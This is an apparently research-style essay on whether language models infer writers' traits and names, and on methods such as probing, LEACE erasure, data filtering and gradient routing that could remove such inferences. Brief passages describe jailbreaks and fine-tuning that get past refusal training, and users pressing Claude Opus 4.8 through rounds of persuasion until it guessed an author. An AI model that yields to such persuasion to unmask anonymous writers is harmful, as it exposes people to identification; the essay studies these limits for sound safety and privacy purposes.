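If a model builds narrow inferences from broad ones, its internal state should contain information about the author even when no question about the author has come up. To look for this information, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut novels into excerpts of up to 128 tokens and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token, from which it predicts the next one. The excerpts ended at arbitrary points, often in the middle of a sentence or even a word, so the next token had no particular connection to the author.

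A linear classifier applied to a language model's internal state could tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy when the excerpts were long enough and the state came from a late layer. Accuracy was low in early layers, where the state still mostly reflects the last token. A more flexible classifier chose the right one of 13 books 75% of the time from 128-token excerpts.

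The errors suggest that the classifier picked up more than each book's characters and plot. It mixed up Woolf's two novels in that set at a rate of 44.8%, compared with 2.1% for Woolf and other authors. For Jane Austen, the figures were 37.5% and 1.5%. It mixed up Herman Melville's two books much less often, at a rate of 6.6%. To rule out memorised text and differences in topic, Sarfati and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 write fiction on the same six themes, and a linear classifier could tell the two versions' texts apart too.

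Two further results are consistent with the classifier relying largely on broad features. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each excerpt, it still told Eliot from Woolf 97% of the time, so word choice alone was enough. Accuracy also stopped improving once the classifier could use the roughly 16 directions in the model's internal space along which excerpts varied most. Directions this prominent are more likely to represent features such as period, setting and register than two particular novelists, and those features differ greatly between Eliot's English village in the early 1800s and Woolf's London in the 1920s. Comparing two authors who share all of these features would measure narrow inference better, but the test did not include such a pair.

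Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, also looked for a model's representation of its user. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal state of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training data came from thousands of conversations in which language models played users with known traits. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, and many people took this as evidence that chat models maintain a representation of the user.

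A recent check weakens that evidence considerably. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words and short strings of letters, with no language model at all:

| Trait | Probe on the model's internal state | Classifier on the wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

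The invented users revealed their traits so plainly that a probe could add almost nothing. Garg says this means the published scores can't establish that the model has a picture of its user, though it doesn't show that the model lacks one. The word counts partly picked up the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on others by Llama 2, its accuracy on the three traits he could test fell to between 76% and 90%.

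Testing on unfamiliar clues would be more informative. A word-count classifier can learn that "hook turn" points to Melbourne only if its training data links the two, whereas a language model may have learned this already. Researchers could train a probe for location on one set of local clues and test it on a completely different set. If the probe still worked, the model itself would have to be turning both sets of clues into the same inference. Garg reports a similar result for probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a word-count classifier did no better than chance.

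A similar doubt applies to the novels experiment, since word counts might separate Eliot from Woolf just as well. But the gain from early to late layers shows that the network carries information about the whole excerpt forward to the point of prediction.

A model can also retain a trait without mentioning it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested how chat models use what people reveal when they introduce themselves. It found that two of the models sometimes left out the user's age even when the rest of the answer showed they had retained it. Checking only whether a model states someone's age would miss such cases.

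### Traits without a name attached

This still leaves the objection that traits alone don't supply a name. Even if the posts show beyond doubt that their author is an Irish nurse in her fifties who keeps bees, a model can name her only if it has stored a record connecting those traits to her. In the earlier test with anonymous labels, for example, models that knew nothing about the 15 candidates did little better than random guessing. As with any single rare skill, a model could lack such a record with almost no effect on its loss.

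The systems that identify people most reliably get these records from outside the model. Lermen and colleagues supplied LinkedIn profiles or let an agent search the web, and *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that adds outside sources to its analysis of style and content. A fair objection is that a search engine then does part of the identification, and that no change to the model's training could prevent this.

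The objector's second answer is that a model can use several traits without combining them into an identity. If there were 50 countries, 100 occupations, six age bands, 20 dialects and 200 interests, a model could learn how each of these 376 values changes the probabilities of words, and add up the effects that apply. To treat every combination separately, it would have to learn 120 million cases, nearly all of which describe nobody in its training text. Some pairs of traits do interact. For example, an Irish nurse uses terms from the Irish health service that neither an Irish teacher nor an American nurse would use. But very few words depend on all five traits, so learning how many people have a given combination of all five would do little to reduce a model's loss.

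This is a good argument about what training rewards, but it offers weak protection. If the model uses all five traits to predict the same word, they are probably all present in its internal state at once, and one further step could combine them. That step might be a probe, a question from the user or a web page about local beekeepers pasted into the prompt. A direct experiment would train a model on short biographies of invented people and then show it unsigned posts that reveal the same traits. If the model named the right person without training on such posts, it would have built the narrow inference from parts it already had.

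Missing records also don't prevent someone from linking two accounts. In the Reddit tests, the system had to recognise that two sets of posts came from one person, without naming that person, and the second set supplied all the facts it needed. Linking accounts can be as harmful as naming someone if they use one account under their own name and another to discuss an illness.

### Which inferences fit which account

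| Narrow inference | What it is mainly built from | Needs a stored record of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or native language | Small differences in many words | No |
| Home city | Local words and general knowledge | No |
| Income | Occupation, location and age | No |
| Whether two accounts belong to one person | Traits found in both accounts | No |
| Name of a prolific author | Style, subjects and much text by that author | Yes |
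| Name of an obscure person | A combination of ordinary traits | Yes, in the model or from a search |

Income is the clearest case of a private trait that can be worked out from broad inferences. Someone who knows that a writer is a newly qualified nurse in Dublin can estimate her salary from published pay scales. To stop a model from doing so, a developer would have to remove its knowledge of nursing, Dublin or pay, all of which have legitimate uses. Similarly, a model can place the commuter in Melbourne just by knowing that drivers make hook turns there.

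Sex and native language fit the combination account less well. Each can directly affect how an author uses common words, so each may account for a measurable share of the loss on its own. If so, the objection's first premise is weakest for these two traits.

Prolific authors are the strongest example for the objector. Llama 3 recognised Dickens far more often than Marie Corelli, probably because it had a fuller record of him. In principle, a developer could remove such a record without affecting the model's ability to recognise Victorian fiction. But the two accounts overlap even here. Claude Opus 4.7 needed much more of Kelsey Piper's fiction than of her journalism to name her, so her usual subjects and form probably helped identify her, along with her style.

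The stored record is the only part specific to the nurse. Whether anyone can name her depends on where such a record exists, and developers control only the copies in their own training text.

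## What it costs to remove a narrow inference

Developers who want a model to stop naming or profiling writers can use output suppression, which trains the model not to state an inference, or inference removal, which changes the network or its training data so that the model no longer makes the inference internally. The objection depends on removal, because a model that only withholds a name can still use its guess about the author to predict the next word. Suppression therefore need not raise the loss at all, and a small increase under suppression is not evidence that the increase under removal would also be small.

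### Withholding the answer

The usual form of output suppression is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of an assistant declining a request. It deletes no training text and takes far less computation than training a new model. Its main drawback is that it can make the model less useful. A model that declines to name the author of a pamphlet may also decline to attribute an unsigned quotation for a librarian.

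Refusal training also leaves the ability in place. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review earlier work in which attackers got around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's restrictions) or a little fine-tuning. Jailbreaks are less useful for naming authors than for many other purposes, though. An official who uses one to find out who wrote a pamphlet can't easily check the name the way someone can test wiring instructions on a circuit. Thousands of words of persuasion in the prompt may also have biased the guess.

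*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) defines robust unlearning as training a model to lack the internal mechanism for a task, rather than just to perform badly at it. A model's answers can't show which has happened. When Soni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, for example, the chat model's answers revealed much less about people's ages than the base model's activations did. Anyone who claims to have removed an inference therefore has to test the network's internal state or its token probabilities.

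### Erasing a concept from the internal state

One way to remove an inference is to edit the numbers a trained network computes as it reads. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this method to test which linguistic features BERT relies on. BERT is an older language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. The researchers trained a linear classifier to read a feature, such as the hidden word's part of speech, from BERT's internal state, and deleted the directions the classifier used. They repeated this until no new classifier could beat always guessing the most common answer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

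Deleting anything from a network may harm it, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Without any deletion, BERT was right 57% to 58% of the time.

| Feature removed | Directions deleted | Accuracy without the feature | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
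| Type of named entity | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |

All of these targets are linguistic features, and the effect of removing them on word prediction ranges from severe to barely measurable. Before the deletion, a classifier identified whether a word began a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Yet deleting that information lowered word-prediction accuracy by less than a point. A classifier's success at inferring information about an author from a network's state is therefore weak evidence that prediction would suffer without that information. Elazar and colleagues caution that the network may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case deleting them later would have little effect.

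Their method deletes many more directions than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise one, also called LEACE, which relies on a simple theorem. No linear classifier can detect a concept if, and only if, the average internal vector is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu)$$

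Here *x* is the internal vector and μ is the average over all texts. The matrix *W* rescales the space so that every direction varies equally, *P* keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from *x* removes the information a linear classifier could have used. LEACE deleted 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, while the older method deleted 360.

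This precision let the researchers erase part of speech at every layer of larger models. The loss of LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in 2023, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, an increase of roughly 4 bits per token if a token averages four bytes. Deleting random directions did not change the loss. SAL, another method that hides the concept from every linear classifier, raised it to 3.24. The same removal therefore appeared to add 1.04 or 2.55 bits per byte, depending on the method.

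In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, even LEACE does more than remove its target. Using it to remove part-of-speech information raised the model's loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. A predictor that lacked only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so at least 0.91 bits per byte of the increase must come from damage to other information. This is a direct counterexample to the objection's second premise, although part of speech is a very broad feature that every sentence depends on.

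### Erasing a personal trait

The LEACE researchers also removed an inference about a person, in this case the subject of a text rather than its author. They used short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. After they applied LEACE to BERT's last-layer vector for each biography, linear classifiers could guess the person's gender no better than chance. A classifier trained to predict professions from the original vectors was right 79.3% of the time on those vectors and 77.3% of the time on the edited ones.

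That is a small drop in useful ability. The edit also reduced the classifier's tendency to recognise some professions better in men and others better in women, with the typical difference falling from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose again to 0.158. The experiment did not measure loss on ordinary text. It also edited only the last layer, so BERT could still infer gender and use it in every earlier layer.

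*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers fail, so a nonlinear one, such as a small neural network, may still recover the trait. Even a linear score may rank one group's members above the other's more often than chance, because two groups with the same average can have differently shaped distributions. Newer methods address parts of this problem. SPLINCE gives the same linear guarantee while preserving the relationship between the vectors and the task labels, and distributional erasure tries to make the vectors fully independent of the trait.

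The paper also distinguishes erasing a trait across all the data from erasing it within each category of a task. Suppose that women's vectors are on average one unit higher than men's among nurses and one unit lower among engineers, with equal numbers in each group. Women and men then have the same average overall, so LEACE changes nothing, and anyone who knows the person's profession can still infer their gender from the vector.

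Author identity is also harder to erase than a trait with few values. The average activations for a trait with *k* values can differ in up to *k* − 1 directions, and LEACE deletes all of them. That is one direction for sex, recorded as male or female, but the limit for a million authors is far above the 4,096 directions in LLaMA 7B. Authors' averages differ partly because they write about different subjects in different dialects and genres, so erasing every difference between authors would remove the broad inferences as well. A developer could erase only the differences among authors who share a genre and dialect, which is closer to the coarse posterior that an objector would accept, but doing this for a group of several thousand authors might still delete most of the directions.

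### Filtering documents

Filtering prevents a model from learning something by leaving the relevant text out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to filter out a topic, scientific knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They listed technical terms from 24,453 papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. A weaker version used a classifier on the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those classified as harmless.

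The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, repeating some of the remaining text so that every model saw the same amount. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on hazardous biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues observed no decline on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

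This is good evidence that a large model can lack a body of knowledge with little loss to its other abilities. But the researchers warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged for removal were hazardous.

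The evidence for inferences about authors is spread throughout the training data, so there is no separate body of text to filter out. Almost any document by a woman contains some evidence of her sex, and a model may also learn grammar, history or bicycle repair from that document.

Filtering could still remove the stored record that connects a name to a style. If one author asked to be left out, deleting 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would remove about three millionths of a training set the size of Pythia's, with no noticeable effect on the average loss. But 300,000 authors with that much writing would account for the whole training set, so filtering can't protect everybody. Filtering also wouldn't stop a model from inferring the age or native language of someone whose writing was not in the training set.

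This contrast fits a hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues, who suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents and badly for tendencies that don't require precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models less resistant to attacks. An obscure person's name and biography resemble the hazardous facts, but a writer's sex affects the wording of a huge number of documents, so filtering should do much less to stop a model from inferring it.

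They also found that filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A filtered model could likewise use the Irish nurse's profile if a search engine returned it.

### Filtering individual tokens

Rathi and Radford tried to reduce the waste by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. Their target was also a topic, medicine, and they wanted to preserve biology, a closely related subject. They trained a classifier to judge from the surrounding words whether each token was medical, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters using two methods. Loss masking kept medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. The other method replaced those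 tokens with a placeholder, so they were removed from the input as well.

The largest model trained with the placeholder had the same loss on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computation about thirtyfold. The model trained with the placeholder scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, with no noticeable decline in other subjects. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering produced a lower loss on biology than document filtering at the same loss on medicine.

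A less prominent result bears more directly on inference. Rathi and Radford found that linear probes could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, but were worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The filtered models could still recognise the broad category but were less able to make finer distinctions within it, which is much what an objector would want for authors. The result may not carry over to authors, however. Rathi and Radford think, plausibly, that the models learned to separate tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not, and there is no such boundary around a particular person's writing.

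Names are an exception, because a filter can find them. Loss masking would stop training from directly rewarding the prediction of a byline, but a model could still read the byline at the top of an article and learn how that person writes. Replacing the name with a placeholder would prevent both. Neither method would remove the reward for recognising authors from ordinary words, which in the earlier example was at least 15 times as large as the reward for predicting the byline. Someone could mask those words too, but a model also learns how to write by predicting words like "whilst" and the choice between a comma and a dash.

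### Confining a skill to removable parameters

Gradient routing trains a model on unwanted text but controls where in the network it learns from that text. In ordinary training, the gradient for each example shows how every parameter should change to lower the loss. Cloud and colleagues block part of the gradient for selected examples, so that those examples mainly change one region of the network. After training, they delete that region.

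In one test, the researchers trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories and tried to remove a topic defined by keywords. A fifth of the stories belonged to the topic because they mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. When the researchers labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering out the labelled stories did. But routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and raised it more when applied to more of the data. This suggests that removing traits such as sex or native language would raise the loss further, since almost all text contains evidence of them and a developer would have to route almost all of it.

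They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "influenza" and "genome", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the region at first raised the loss by 2.4 bits per token on virology text and 2.8 bits on ordinary web text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage, and tried to re-teach it virology from two documents. After that, its loss was still 0.26 bits higher than at the start on virology and 0.05 bits higher on ordinary text. The 0.05-bit increase is 1.1% of the loss, about the same as the whole reduction in loss from knowing the author in the Reddit experiments.

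Shilov and colleagues reduced the side effects with a method called selective gradient masking. It treats training examples in three ways:

- On text about the target, only the removable parameters change.
- On text that is clearly about something else, the removable parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without them.
- On text that the classifier is unsure about, training proceeds as usual and can change everything.

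The researchers tested the method on a language and a topic. They removed Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, and biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, the Wikipedia model had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered text. The increase was spread broadly over biology tokens, which suggests that the model had lost more than a few technical terms.

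The method required 6% more computation to reach a given loss on general knowledge. If a developer instead saved that computation by making the model 6% smaller, the loss would rise by about 0.5%, based on the exponent measured for Pythia. Removed abilities generally return if someone trains the model further on the target. They return quickly after most methods that edit a finished model, and much more slowly after data filtering or selective gradient masking.

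Confining a skill during training also avoids having to find it afterwards, which is hard because networks often spread a skill over many components, as Michaud and colleagues found. It doesn't require complete labels either. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a network, that dimension also came to represent "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", an effect they call absorption. Absorption could help a developer who can label only a few of the passages that reveal an author. But it could also draw in skills worth keeping, as the Texas example suggests. A region trained to recognise gwern might absorb part of the model's knowledge of essays about statistics, and deleting that region would remove that knowledge too.

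### From topics to people

| Experiment | Target | Kind of target | Measured cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | Broad part of speech | Linguistic feature | Word prediction fell from 57.0% to 33.3% |
| *LEACE*, every layer of LLaMA 7B | Part of speech | Linguistic feature | Loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte |
| *LEACE*, last layer of BERT | Gender of a biography's subject | Inference about a person | Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% |
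| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Topic | No decline observed in unrelated abilities |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Topic | Slightly worse at biology |
| Cloud and colleagues | Virology | Topic | Loss on ordinary text rose by 1.1% |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Topic | 6% more computation for the same general loss |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most are also for targets that a classifier can find in the text. A document's relevance to virology is usually clear from its content, but its author's sex or native language shows up in small differences in wording, and the label has to come from another source.

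Adversarial training is better suited to such traits because it needs labelled writers but no separate body of text. A second network learns to predict the trait from the main network's internal state, while the main network learns to prevent this and still do its own task. Elazar and Goldberg tested this approach on demographic traits in 2018. Elazar and colleagues describe the removal as incomplete because some of the information remained in the network. The result therefore shows more about how difficult removal is than about how much it harms performance.

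For the objection, it helps to separate the rise in loss after a removal into two parts:

$$\text{rise in loss} = \text{value of the removed inference} + \text{side effects}$$

Losing the inference itself raises the loss only slightly if the inference has a small loss share. The side effects of removing it depend on the method and on how much of the network the inference shares with other skills. If recognising one author lowers the loss by 2 parts in 100 million and the side effects raise it by 1%, the side effects are 500,000 times as large as the inference's contribution. A small share therefore guarantees a small total rise only if the side effects shrink along with the target. The experiments on topics suggest that side effects can be modest, but none of them removed anything nearly as small as one author.

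The effect on useful abilities is also uncertain. Tests of science and common sense would probably show little change if a model stopped inferring who wrote a text, but they omit most of the tasks that depend on the inference, such as continuing an essay in its author's voice. Loss would not measure the damage either, because models with equal loss can differ in ability. A fair test would be to remove information about one trait, such as native language, from a model, check with nonlinear classifiers that it is gone, and then measure both the loss on ordinary prose and performance on tasks that depend on the trait.

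### Claude Opus 4.8 and author identification

After Claude Opus 4.7 had named several writers from unpublished text, some people repeated their tests on its successor, Opus 4.8. A writer with a very small online presence used prompts as close as possible to those that had worked before. Opus 4.8 refused much more often and never guessed the right name. Another person needed four rounds of persuasion before Opus 4.8 would guess, and its first twenty names did not include the right one. Opus 4.7 had identified the author from the same text and prompt without refusing. A third person also got worse results with Opus 4.8 on a small set of samples.

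The reports do not all agree. The person who needed four rounds of persuasion had earlier received a correct answer from Opus 4.8 after giving it 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed. So the new model could still identify some authors, at least sometimes.

These tests were uncontrolled. The testers were self-selected and chose their own texts, their prompts varied, and nobody recorded the probability that either model assigned to the correct name. Opus 4.7's results had also been inconsistent, so some of the difference between the models could be chance. At least three explanations fit the results.

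Anthropic may have trained the model to be reluctant to name authors, perhaps to protect anonymous writers. Users described refusals in which the model wrote that it couldn't do the task and that reports about earlier versions were mistaken or manipulative. One user said its visible reasoning sometimes came close to the author's actual profession, even when the text was about something else, before it declined to give a name. Such training would suppress the output, and the network might still identify authors as well as before. The same reluctance could be a side effect of training the model not to make claims it isn't sure of. Reluctance explains the wrong guesses less well, unless the training also made the model put less work into guessing.

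Changes in the training data are another possibility. Anthropic could have used more text written by other models, which would reduce the share written by identifiable people, or removed author labels to clean the data. It could also have dropped an exercise that happened to improve author identification. In any of these cases, the newer model might really be worse at the inference without anyone at Anthropic having intended it.

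The third explanation is that Opus 4.8 is generally less capable than Opus 4.7. It reportedly scored lower on some unrelated tests too, including VendingBench 2, in which a model runs a simulated business. A broad decline may also have made it worse at this task, although a few lower scores are weak evidence of one.

The cause is not publicly known, and more than one of these changes may have happened together. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by running the byline test on the base versions of both models. If the two did equally well, the difference would have to come from later training. If the newer one did worse, its loss on ordinary text would help show whether the decline was specific to authors.
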